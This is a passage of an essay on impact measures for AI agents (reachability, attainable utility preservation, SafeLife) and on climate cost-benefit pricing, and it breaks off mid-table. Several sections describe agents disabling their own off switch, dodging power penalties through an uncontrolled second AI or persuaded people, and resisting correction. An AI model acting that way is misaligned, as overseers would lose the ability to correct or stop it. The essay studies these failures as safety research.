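Some measures focus on what an agent can still undo. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

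R(x; y) = max E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, the maximum is over all the ways it could behave, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(s; b), where s is the actual state and b is the baseline.

This measure reaches its maximum penalty of 1 as soon as the agent can't return to the baseline. Further damage adds nothing, so breaking a hundred vases carries the same penalty as breaking one. This problem appeared in the box test, where the agent has to push a box out of its way, either to the right, where it can still be moved, or down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. Even after pushing the box to the right, the agent can't restore the starting state exactly, because it ends up on the wrong side of the box. Both moves therefore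 carried a penalty of 1, and the agent took the shorter path, which pushed the box into the corner. Most climate plans are irreversible in this strict sense, so an AI that had cut down one ancient forest could cut down the rest without increasing its penalty.

Relative reachability counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d = average over all states x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

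Pushing the box into a corner makes it impossible to reach any state where the box is somewhere else, so this move gets a larger penalty than pushing the box to the right.

The relative reachability penalty still rises more slowly as damage mounts. Suppose a room contains only vases, each intact or broken, and γ is 1. Breaking the first vase puts half of all possible combinations out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 with the second vase and 0.999 with the tenth, so breaking ninety more adds almost nothing. If the vases were species, the measure would protect the first few strongly and the rest hardly at all. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from people, which might correct this.

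The exact calculation also compares every pair of states. A world with only thirty yes-or-no features has about a billion states, and so about a billion billion pairs.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the full set of states with a short list of auxiliary goals, which the AI isn't pursuing but might be able to achieve. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the formula as

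R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × average over goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. If the agent can still achieve many different goals about as well as it could before an action, that action has probably not ruined the world for the goal people really have.

AUP penalizes increases in ability as well as decreases, because an agent that becomes better at achieving everything has gained power. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small world where the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty covered only decreases, but not when it covered increases too.

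In an invented example, an AI has the task of limiting global warming, and its designer chooses three auxiliary goals: food supply, forest recovery, and the ability to stop the plan without causing new harm. Each scores 10 if the AI does nothing.

| Plan | Task reward | Food supply | Forest recovery | Freedom to stop | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar | 60 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0.67 |
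| Energy crops | 80 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Stratospheric aerosols | 95 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

Aerosols have the highest total until λ reaches 10.5, when wind and solar overtake them. Once λ passes 90, every plan scores below zero and the AI does nothing. Energy crops never win, because they have the same penalty as aerosols, 4, and a lower reward. The penalties are equal only because the measure takes an average. Energy crops ruin most of the forest's recovery, while aerosols leave people unable to stop using them without a termination shock.

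*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP preserves the agent's own options, not other people's. In the example, if the AI could buy grain abroad, its ability to supply food might stay at 10 while local farmers lost their land. Naiff and Goel add that a powerful enough agent could do great harm and still be able to achieve its goals. It could also avoid a penalty on gaining power by building a second AI that it doesn't control, or by persuading people to act for it, because the formula counts only the first agent's abilities. A list of variables describing the world doesn't have this loophole.

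### The SafeLife experiments

The first tests of AUP used worlds with a few dozen states. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested it in SafeLife, a set of computer-generated levels with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect its reward, so any damage to them is a side effect. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells at the end differ from those that would have been there without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score.

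The agent had one auxiliary goal, which nobody chose for its meaning. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's view of the grid into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal from different positions. It then usually trained on the real task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

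| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build grey patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The team also tried a naive penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It prevented more damage than AUP when the agent had to remove red cells or build among many green ones, but the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the naive agent wandered and usually earned no reward. This counts in favour of AUP for planetary goals, because much of the planet changes without the AI.

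The size of the benefit is uncertain even in SafeLife. In a second set of runs on the easiest building task, AUP had just over half the side effects of the unpenalized agent, compared with 28 per cent in the first set, while earning 98 per cent of the reward. The team also tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. AUP changes only what the agent learns to do, so the agent can still make damaging mistakes while learning.

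In SafeLife, adding auxiliary goals lowered the average reward from 30.9 with one goal to 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. Turner and colleagues had found that more goals helped in smaller worlds, and they could not fully explain the reversal. They suspect that one goal is enough in SafeLife because destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve. A climate AI couldn't rely on harm affecting most goals in this way. In the three-plan example, aerosols lower food supply and forest recovery by only 2 each but freedom to stop by 8, so a designer who used only one of the first two goals would miss most of the harm.

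### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same world later. A broken vase can't hold flowers. They therefore add a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

extra reward = β × D × average over tasks i of V_i(s).

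Each task is to reach a particular state, and V_i(s) is γ^N, where N is the number of steps needed to get there. The weight β sets how much future tasks count relative to the present one, and D adjusts for the chance that the present task is about to end.

With this reward alone, the agent took the sushi off the conveyor belt because some future tasks might involve sushi. To prevent this, the team added an imaginary second agent that starts from the baseline state. The real agent gets credit for a task only when both agents could have finished it, so the value becomes γ^max(N, N′), where N′ is the number of steps the second agent needs. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the second agent can't complete any task that needs it, and the real agent gains nothing by taking it. In a world without chance events, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, and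 the proof that it removes the incentive to interfere covers only such worlds.

In a puzzle with two coins to collect and two boxes in the way, agents without the future-task reward left both boxes permanently stuck, while agents with it went around them. With three coins and three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the values instead left about one box stuck per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the reward. In a simpler test, the agent using estimates still broke the vase in about one attempt in eight.

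The team gave every goal state the same weight. In a small room, this is a reasonable way to avoid choosing which goals matter more. But nearly all possible arrangements of a planet's matter are ones nobody would ever ask for, so equal weights would mostly protect the ability to reach useless states.

### A penalty derived from uncertainty

These measures began as plausible rules that worked in tests. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli tried to derive a penalty from a more basic problem in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022). In this problem, a person tells the agent the true goal only after a delay. Until then, the agent knows only how likely each possible goal is. The paper proves that the best policy balances the average reward over those goals against the agent's ability to pursue whichever one turns out to be correct.

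If the chance of learning the true goal is the same at every step, p, an agent behaves optimally when it maximizes

average reward − p/(1 − p) × average over goals of [V(b) − V(s)],

with a suitably adjusted discount for later rewards. V(s) is the most reward the agent could earn for a goal from the actual state, and V(b) is the same quantity from the baseline. The fraction p/(1 − p) plays the part of λ. It is about 0.01 if the agent has a 1 per cent chance of learning the goal at each step, and 1 if the chance is even. An agent that expects correction soon should therefore put more weight on keeping its options open. Even a small fraction can matter, because it multiplies a difference in long-run reward.

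The formula explains less about the other two design choices. Nothing the agent does can affect V(b), so the baseline makes no difference to its decisions. The formula also rewards gains in ability, which AUP penalizes. An agent that followed the formula might take the sushi in case the true goal turned out to require it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived AUP or any other existing method, and that choosing a baseline still depends more on judgment than on established principles.

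They also assume that the agent can't influence when the correction arrives. They warn that in practice, an agent that tries to maximize its own power might prevent people from correcting it. For a planetary AI, the correction might come from a new government or a generation not yet born, and the AI would have decades to influence both.

The team tested AUP by this standard. They let agents act for ten steps, revealed a new goal, and scored how well the agents could do overall. In a small world where the agent could wedge a box, AUP did better than an unpenalized agent on 78 per cent of 1,000 random goals. In another, where the agent could bump into a person, AUP did better on only 49 per cent. When the goal was to finish the task without the side effect, AUP did better by a wide margin in both worlds. It lost very little even when the team reversed that goal, so the agent had kept both possibilities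 open.

### Beyond small simulated worlds

Most of this evidence comes from small grid worlds, and even SafeLife is tiny compared with a single farm. Later researchers have applied the ideas to other kinds of systems. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot planner that takes into account the expected effort of future tasks. When it has to move a block out of the way, it avoids putting the block in a spot that the next task will need, even if this takes slightly more effort at first.

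*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly looked for side effects of language-model agents when evaluating a finished model. There are some exceptions. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replaced AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from weaker AI models, which cut ethical violations in one text adventure game by about two-fifths without lowering the reward. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a direct penalty for harming absent teams reduced that harm but also made agents less helpful. Neither test involved anything like a forest or a food market.

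### Change and harm

A measure of change can favour the more harmful of two plans. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for its rate of production and penalised for the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with a plant that isn't running. Suppose, using invented quantities, that one reaction produces a tonne of toxic waste, while another makes just as much of the product but releases five tonnes of oxygen. The AI picks the toxic reaction because it releases less. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because the AI still prefers the toxic reaction unless the weight is high enough to make it shut the plant down.

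Penalizing all change also discourages improvements. If the AI found a way to remove CO2 at no cost while doing another job, Lindner and colleagues would want it to do so, but it would incur a penalty. In the three-plan example, suppose the builders of the wind and solar farms also planted trees, raising forest recovery from 9 to 14. The plan's average change would rise from 0.67 to 1.67, and the AI would choose aerosols until λ reached 15 instead of 10.5. Penalizing decreases alone would lower that threshold to about 9.5, but it would also restore the AI's incentive to disable the off switch.

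One remedy is to choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, but the result then depends heavily on which goals the designer chooses. If the designer leaves out freedom to stop, the aerosol plan scores best until λ reaches 35. If the designer keeps it but splits forest recovery into separate goals for tropical, temperate and northern forests, each with the same scores as before, the aerosol plan scores best until λ reaches about 14.6. The plans and their effects are the same in both cases. Lindner and colleagues conclude that specifying these values is still an open problem, and that a designer can get them wrong just as easily as the original reward.

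Naiff and Goel offer the partial defence that people may agree more readily about what counts as a large change than about whether it is good. They suggest that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called invading Poland a high-impact act. Where people disagree, the AI could treat an act as high-impact if anyone does. This rule seems sensible for a household robot, but applied to eight billion people it would probably forbid every climate plan, including wind farms, because somebody would regard each as a drastic change.

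### When the goal itself is an enormous change

Even a measure with perfect values would penalize success, as in the asteroid example. The designer could leave temperature and CO2 off the list of variables, but harvests, rainfall and sea level depend on them and would change too, so the measure would still count the effect. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that permitting one chosen effect should be easier than listing every harm, because people usually know what they want an AI to achieve.

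Besides dividing the work between two AIs, which fails once they can observe each other, they suggest exempting the AI's output. Suppose the AI can send one message, O, and a random process might have produced the same message without it. The penalty then compares only worlds in which that message exists:

R = max |P(V given X and O) − P(V given ¬X and O)|.

The AI gets no penalty for the effects of its message, but any other influence it has on the world still counts. A climate AI could therefore write a plan for governments but couldn't secretly buy land or manipulate an election. This restriction would be useful, and people could read the plan before acting on it, but it doesn't address the side effects of the plan itself. If the message recommends energy crops and governments follow it, farmers are displaced in both of the worlds being compared, so the penalty is zero.

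A more promising proposal compares worlds in which the result is the same. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that recommends one stock out of a thousand. If the stock does better than all the others, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares a world in which the AI chose the winning stock with one in which a random choice happened to pick it. Getting rich is therefore not penalized, but any other change the AI makes is. They call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes a result that was already possible more likely.

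A designer could adapt this to the climate by comparing the AI's world with one in which people limited warming to the same level without its help. Suppose they would have done so mainly with wind and solar, leaving the three auxiliary goals at 9, 9 and 10. The wind and solar plan now has no penalty, while energy crops and aerosols each have an average change of 3.33. Aerosols still score best until λ reaches 10.5, and wind and solar score best at every higher weight. Doing nothing never scores best, so the designer can use a heavy penalty without blocking the whole programme.

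The right comparison world is hard to find. A random choice has a one in a thousand chance of picking the best stock, and the rest of the world can be ordinary when it does. But if people would probably have missed the climate target without the AI, the worlds in which they met it may be unusual in other ways. Emissions might have fallen because of a war or an economic collapse, for example. If food supply stood at 5 in that world, a plan that caused the same hunger would look harmless, and AUP would penalize a plan that kept people fed. This problem gets worse as the target becomes more ambitious.

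Armstrong and Levinstein also consider having an AI learn a general concept of low impact in a safe situation and then apply it elsewhere. They don't know how to rule out a concept that fits the safe situation perfectly but allows disaster outside it, such as "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on".

For a planetary goal, people would therefore have to describe an acceptable way of reaching the target and use that as the comparison. An existing climate pathway could serve as a first draft, if somebody had checked its effects on land, food and the people who live there. The AI could then look for improvements on that pathway, and would be penalised for departing from it in other ways. This would extend Armstrong and Levinstein's idea to a planet, but people would have to make many of the judgements about side effects before the AI starts.

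## Putting a price on side effects

A designer who knows which changes do harm can charge the AI for each of them separately instead of penalizing change in general. Economists do this by converting every effect into money. If hᵢ is the amount of one kind of harm and pᵢ is its price per unit, the objective becomes

**net benefit = benefits − costs − sum of (pᵢ × hᵢ).**

Each price works like a separate penalty weight. The chemical plant that chose a tonne of toxic waste over five tonnes of oxygen would choose the oxygen if toxic waste cost $1,000 a tonne and oxygen cost nothing. Good side effects can add to the score, so an AI that closed a coal plant would score higher for the cleaner air. But the prices are hard to estimate, and climate economists have been trying for more than thirty years.

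### How DICE works

The best-known attempt is the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE), which the Yale economist William Nordhaus developed around 1990. It is a cost-benefit integrated assessment model (IAM), so it weighs climate damage against the cost of preventing it. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version, DICE-2023. It treats the world as one economy that makes a single good, and moves forward in five-year steps:

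1. Capital, labour and technology produce output.
2. Output releases greenhouse gases, apart from the share μ that climate policy eliminates.
3. A small climate model converts emissions into warming, T.
4. A damage function converts warming into a loss of output.
5. People consume or invest what remains after climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions.
6. The model adds up the welfare that people get from consumption, giving later years less weight.

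A solver chooses the emissions cuts and investment in each period that maximize total welfare. Solar geoengineering is not among its options.

With D as the share of output lost to climate damage and A as the share spent on cutting emissions, the central equations are

net output = gross output × (1 − A) × (1 − D),

D = 0.003467 × T²,

A = θ × μ^2.6.

Warming of 3 °C costs 3.1 per cent of output, and 4.5 °C costs 7 per cent. Eliminating all emissions in 2020 would have cost about 11 per cent of output (θ ≈ 0.11), while halving them would have cost less than 2 per cent.

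The last cuts cost much more than the first, so the optimal policy cuts emissions until avoiding another tonne would cost more than the harm that tonne does. In 2050, avoiding the next tonne costs $515 × μ^1.6, where μ is the share of emissions already eliminated, so avoiding the last tonne costs $515. The optimal policy cuts emissions by 39 per cent that year. The formula then gives a cost of about $114, close to the $115 carbon price that Barrage and Nordhaus report.

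Economists call the harm from one more tonne of CO2 the social cost of carbon, measured as the value today of all the consumption that people will lose because of that tonne. In the DICE-2023 model, this cost is $66 for a tonne released in 2020 under current policies.

### How much the future counts

Most of the harm from a tonne of CO2 comes decades after its release, so the social cost of carbon depends heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which a loss shrinks in value with each year of delay. At 1.5 per cent a year, $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth about $226 billion today. At 4.5 per cent, the starting rate in DICE-2023, it is worth about $12 billion. The table shows what happens when Barrage and Nordhaus hold the rate constant.

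| Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years | Social cost of carbon in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 billion | $485 |
| 2% | $138 billion | $176 |
| 3% | $52 billion | $87 |
| 4% | $20 billion | $49 |
| 5% | $8 billion | $32 |

The rate combines two judgements. In its simplest form,

r = ρ + φ × g,

where g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The first term, ρ, discounts the welfare of later generations merely because they come later. The second term reflects the idea that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, and φ sets how much less. In their 2023 working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus used ρ = 1 per cent and φ = 1.5, so if consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, the discount rate is 4 per cent. The published version also adjusts for uncertain growth and for the riskiness of climate investments.

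Barrage and Nordhaus chose these values to match the returns that investors get. The argument is that $12 billion invested at 4.5 per cent would grow to $1 trillion in a century, so spending more than that to prevent $1 trillion of damage would leave future people worse off than investing the money for them. This is sound if somebody sets the money aside and if money can replace what the warming destroys, but neither is safe to assume. No government keeps a fund for the people whose delta will flood in 2126. Many philosophers also see no reason to value people's welfare less because of when they are born.

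An AI would apply the discount rate it was given to every side effect it priced, so a high rate would favor plans whose harms arrive late.

### The damage function

The 3.1 per cent loss of output at 3 °C is the sum of three numbers. Of this, 1.6 percentage points come from a review of published studies and 1 point comes from a study of tipping points, such as melting ice sheets. Barrage and Nordhaus add the last 0.5 points as a "judgmental adjustment" for whatever the other two leave out. They acknowledge that the studies they reviewed generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. Many of the side effects in a planetary plan are therefore counted together within that 0.5 points.

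In the working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on the damage function for large temperature increases, because they fitted it to estimates for warming of 1 to 4 °C. At 12 °C, the formula implies that half of the world's output would remain, although much of the planet would be too hot for people to work outdoors. Unlike an economist who had read the paper, an AI that had only the equation would not know to avoid using it at such temperatures.

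Revisions to these inputs have changed the "optimal" amount of warming considerably. According to *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, the 2016 version of DICE gave about 3.5 °C in 2100, 0.2 °C higher than the 2013 version. DICE-2023 gives 2.6 °C, mainly because Barrage and Nordhaus nearly doubled the damage estimate, lowered the discount rate and let the model cut gases other than industrial CO2. Holding warming to 2 °C passes the cost-benefit test if they use a constant discount rate of 2 per cent, or replace their damage function with one that gives a 9 per cent loss at 3 °C.

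Other researchers have reached stricter targets with the same model. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* ran DICE-2013 with damages based on the observed relationship between temperature and economic growth, and found that the Paris target was the best policy. *The mortality cost of carbon* changed DICE-2016 only by adding deaths from heat. This raised the social cost of carbon from $37 to $258, so a harm that the model had largely left out added about six times as much as all the harms it had included. The optimal policy changed from gradual cuts to ending emissions by 2050.

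DICE also gives nearly the same score to quite different plans. In DICE-2023, the optimal policy is worth $120 trillion more than current policies, and a policy that keeps warming below 2 °C is worth $107 trillion more. The difference between the two is less than 0.2 per cent of the total value of future consumption. Barrage and Nordhaus explain that welfare changes little near its peak. A government that misses the optimum slightly therefore loses little, but an AI that always takes the highest-scoring plan would accept 0.6 °C of extra warming for a gain far smaller than the uncertainty in the model.

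### Objections to the method

In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called such models "close to useless" for analysing policy. He argued that modellers choose inputs such as the discount rate arbitrarily and that their damage functions have no basis in theory or data. He also thought that the models provide no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which matters most to the result, and that their precise outputs give a false impression of knowledge.

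Barrage and Nordhaus accept that climate damages are extremely difficult to estimate reliably, but consider such estimates indispensable for balancing the cost of cutting emissions against the harm emissions cause. They also point out that several models give similar social costs of carbon once they use the same discount rate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models draw on overlapping studies and will all omit any harm that those studies all omit.

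Pindyck's criticism of the damage function has held up better than his claim that the function rests on no data. Economists now have many more studies of how heat affects deaths, crops and growth, but those studies cover about 1 °C of warming, and economists still have to guess how damage changes beyond that.

Another objection is that unlikely disasters can dominate the calculation, as the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists have to estimate from limited data how widely the possible outcomes vary. Weitzman proved that this added uncertainty produces a "fat tail", in which probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

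Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion, a 1 in 20 chance of one that costs $2 trillion, a 1 in 40 chance of one that costs $4 trillion, and so on. Each adds $100 billion to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the probability instead falls to a quarter of its previous value each time the damage doubles, the total is only $200 billion. Weitzman's theorem is that the expected loss from climate change is infinite if the tails are fat and aversion to risk is strong enough. The result does not depend on a low discount rate, because a large enough loss outweighs any discount.

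Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under those conditions. Capping how bad the worst outcome can be makes the total finite. But if the tail is fat, the answer then depends mostly on the cap, another number that somebody has to choose with little evidence. An AI given a very high cap would devote almost everything to preventing a remote catastrophe and accept large, certain harms along the way, while one given a low cap would ignore the catastrophe.

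*The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change* (Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor, 2021) argues that the whole framework rests on flawed foundations, and that the flaws matter most when the risks are immense and the economy has to change radically. It draws several examples from DICE. Technology in DICE improves on a fixed schedule whatever governments do, so a programme that lowered the price of solar panels by buying millions of them would get no credit for doing so. DICE also leaves out the effect of burning fossil fuels on public health.

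Treating the world as a single economy hides who bears the harm. With φ = 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about 32 times as much to someone with a tenth of another person's income. DICE uses this principle to give less weight to richer people in the future, but it cannot do the same for rich and poor people alive at the same time, because the model assumes that everyone in a given year has the same consumption. A plan that took $1 million from farmers in Malawi and gave $1.1 million to landowners in Canada would therefore count as an improvement. Barrage and Nordhaus write that the model is not an argument that the existing distribution of incomes is desirable.

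Stern and colleagues want economists to study how best to manage the change to net zero, instead of using a model to calculate how much warming is optimal. Their approach doesn't need a price on climate damage, but it still needs prices on the side effects of getting to net zero.

The usual defence of pricing is that leaving a harm out of a calculation prices it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Pindyck accepted this point despite his criticism of the models. He thought the US government's estimate at the time could serve as a rough starting point for a carbon tax, because it would at least establish that emissions have a cost.

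### The spread of recent estimates

For a few years the estimates seemed to be converging. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, published in 2022, put the social cost of carbon at $185 a tonne, with a range of $44 to $413, using a 2 per cent discount rate. The US government's figure was then $51, but the Biden administration later adopted $190 (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). DICE-2023 gives $176, also at a 2 per cent discount rate.

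In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2026) put the social cost of carbon at more than $1,200 per tonne of CO2. Earlier studies mostly compared hot and cool years within each country. Bilal and Känzig instead studied how the world economy responds to natural swings in global temperature, which are much more closely correlated with extreme weather than local swings are. They estimate that each 1 °C of warming lowers world output by more than 20 per cent in the long run. In the DICE-2023 model, 1 °C of warming lowers output by about a third of 1 per cent.

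Their method can detect harms that country-by-country studies miss, such as storms and disrupted trade. However, each year provides only one global temperature, so there are few independent observations, and a recession that happened to follow a warm year could distort the result. The estimate has also changed a good deal. In a May 2024 draft, Bilal and Känzig put the loss at 12 per cent and the social cost of carbon at $1,065. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, places their result at the upper end of current damage estimates.

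Differences this large would greatly change what an AI did. With DICE's costs for 2050, an AI would cut emissions by about 18 per cent at a price of $32 a tonne and 54 per cent at $190. At $1,200, which is more than the cost of avoiding the last tonne, it would eliminate emissions as fast as it could.

Another very high estimate proved unreliable. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature* that projected damages of $38 trillion a year by 2049. Retraction Watch (2025) describes two critiques that followed. In one, critics pointed out that the study implied a 62 per cent loss of world output by 2100, about three times as much as similar estimates, and that removing faulty data for Uzbekistan brought the result back into line with them. In the other, Christof Schötz argued that Kotz and his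 colleagues had understated the uncertainty in their results and that the corrected results were not statistically significant.

*Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. The authors accepted most of the criticism and had already posted a revised analysis, which lowered the projected income loss over 26 years from 19 to 17 per cent but widened the uncertainty range. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research said in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change, will resubmit* (2025) that the authors would submit a new version for peer review. Schötz thought the revision had not fixed the problem he raised.

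The correction came more than a year and a half after the study was published. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* recounts that by then a network of central banks and financial supervisors had used the original version to update its climate scenarios. An AI that took its damage estimates from the study could have spent that time closing factories or buying land.

### The United States stops pricing carbon

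The US government no longer uses a standard social cost of carbon. The memo *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) tells federal agencies to limit their analysis of greenhouse gases to the minimum the law requires. Even when a court ruling requires an agency to count emissions, the memo tells it not to put a dollar value on their effects. Jeffrey Clark, then the White House's acting regulatory chief, argued that the estimates are too uncertain and would lead officials to weigh doubtful dollar figures against more concrete costs. He lists the discount rate and future economic growth among the uncertainties, but also whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which climate scientists settled long ago.

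Michael Greenstone, a University of Chicago economist who helped introduce the social cost of carbon into US policy, told the journalist Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide decisions.

The first large decisions under the new approach show how much the missing price matters. In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and officials claimed savings of more than $1.3 trillion. *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* (McDonald, 2026) reports that this figure includes none of the standards' benefits. The EPA's analysis gave no value to climate damage or local air pollution, and counted only the first two and a half years of fuel savings from more efficient vehicles.

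*Losing the Endangerment Finding*, by economists at Resources for the Future, included the climate damage and estimated the effect on car buyers directly. It found that repealing the standards for cars and light trucks alone would cost society at least $700 billion by 2050. Resources for the Future is not neutral about the method, since its researchers led the study that produced the $185 estimate. But part of the correction is the fuel that drivers will have to buy, which does not depend on any carbon price.

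In September 2026, the EPA repealed most of the carbon standards for power plants. *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, gives the EPA's estimate of the savings as $160 billion. In November, Resources for the Future estimated that the health benefits lost through the repeal were worth more than twice that, before counting any climate damage. Those health losses come from fine particles and ozone, so even a perfect price on CO2 would not have covered them.

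Clark has a point that a column of dollar figures can make a guess look like a measurement. But an AI that maximizes the column cannot take into account climate damage that is left out of it, whereas officials can still describe that damage in words and consider it when they decide.

### How an AI would use wrong prices

An optimizer favors whatever is priced too low, so errors in its prices do not cancel out. In an invented example, an AI has to find a million hectares for energy crops and can choose among ten kinds of land. Using a hectare of any kind does $2,000 of harm a year, but the designer has priced wetland at $1,000 and the other nine correctly. If the AI used equal amounts of each, it would use 100,000 hectares of wetland and underestimate the harm by $100 million a year. An AI that minimizes cost uses only wetland and underestimates the harm by $1 billion a year. If the designer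 had instead priced wetland at $3,000, the AI would have used other land and the error would have added no harm.

The problem grows as the AI considers more plans. Suppose that every available plan is worth nothing, but the AI's estimate of each plan's value is off by a random amount, typically $10 billion in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of 10 plans will appear to be worth about $15 billion, the best of 1,000 about $32 billion, and the best of a million about $49 billion. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. A government comparing three proposals would hardly notice it, but an AI searching through millions would mostly find plans whose harms it has underpriced.

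This has already happened in carbon markets. Credits for destroying HFC-23 sold for about forty times what it cost to destroy the gas, and they came to dominate the UN scheme.

A designer can make the AI more cautious by charging it the top of the plausible range for each harm. This works for wetlands, but no carbon price is cautious, because a price that discourages emissions also rewards everything the AI does to reduce them. Suppose a hectare of energy crops avoids 10 tonnes of CO2 a year and destroys habitat priced at $5,000. At $190 a tonne, planting the crops would earn the AI $1,900, so it leaves the habitat alone, but at $1,200 a tonne planting would earn $12,000, so it plants them. If the designer wants the habitat to survive whatever the right carbon price turns out to be, the AI needs a rule against using that habitat.

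## Using limits instead of prices

A rule against using a habitat is an extreme kind of limit. More generally, a designer can let an AI pursue its target as far as it likes while forbidding harm beyond a set level. The objective then becomes

**maximize benefit, subject to harm ≤ limit.**

### The same optimum from a price or a limit

Suppose an AI is deciding how many million hectares of energy crops, x, to plant. It uses the best land first, so the value of planting more falls as x grows. In this invented example, that value is 100 − 10x points per million hectares. With no restriction, the AI plants 10 million hectares, the point at which planting more adds no value. A limit of 6 million hectares stops it at 6 million. A penalty of 40 points per million hectares has the same effect, because at 6 million hectares the value of planting more has fallen to 40 points per million.

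The 40 points are the limit's shadow price, the rate at which the AI's score would rise if the designer loosened the limit slightly. Mathematicians call this rate a Lagrange multiplier and usually write it as λ, the letter AI researchers also use for the penalty weight. Lindner and colleagues point out that the penalty weight can be read as a Lagrange multiplier. So a designer who can't say what a hectare is worth can instead say how many hectares the AI may use, and a solver will find the matching λ.

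### When the costs are uncertain

This equivalence assumes that the designer knows what the crops are worth. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out what happens when a planner must set a price or a limit before finding out. Suppose the crops are equally likely to turn out to be worth 20 points less or 20 points more per million hectares than expected.

| Rule | Area planted if crops are worth less | Area planted if crops are worth more |
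|---|---|---|
| Price of 40 | 4 million hectares | 8 million hectares |
| Limit of 6 | 6 million hectares | 6 million hectares |

If every million hectares does 40 points of harm, the price gives the best result in both cases, and the limit does worse by 20 points. But suppose the first 4 million hectares are abandoned farmland where crops do no harm, and the harm from each further hectare then climbs steadily, by 20 points per million hectares. The limit now does better by 20 points. In Weitzman's formula, with the signs rearranged,

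advantage of a price = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²),

where σ² is the variance of the error about costs (400 here), c is how steeply the cost of avoiding harm rises (10), and b is how steeply the harm itself rises (0 in the first case and 20 in the second). A price is better when c is larger than b.

Weitzman's examples of harm that rises steeply include the amount of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming. CO2 is different because, as Weitzman (2018) explains in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, emissions over five or ten years are a tiny fraction of the CO2 already in the air, so each tonne in that period does about the same harm. This strongly favours a price. Many side effects of cutting CO2 are more like the river pollution. For example, farmers can take some of a river's water with little effect, but the fish die if they take too much.

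The formula also shows why prices are risky when an optimizer has many similar options. If c is close to zero and the harm rises at all, a small error in the price leads to far too much or too little of the activity. An AI that can earn $2,000 from each of a million similar hectares will use all of them at a price of $1,999 per hectare and none at $2,001.

### Finding a usable penalty weight

If nobody knows the right λ, a designer can start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designer might lower λ a million times without effect, and that the next step might make the AI dangerous without it ever having been useful. Sometimes smaller steps wouldn't help, as in this invented case.

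| Plan | Task reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|
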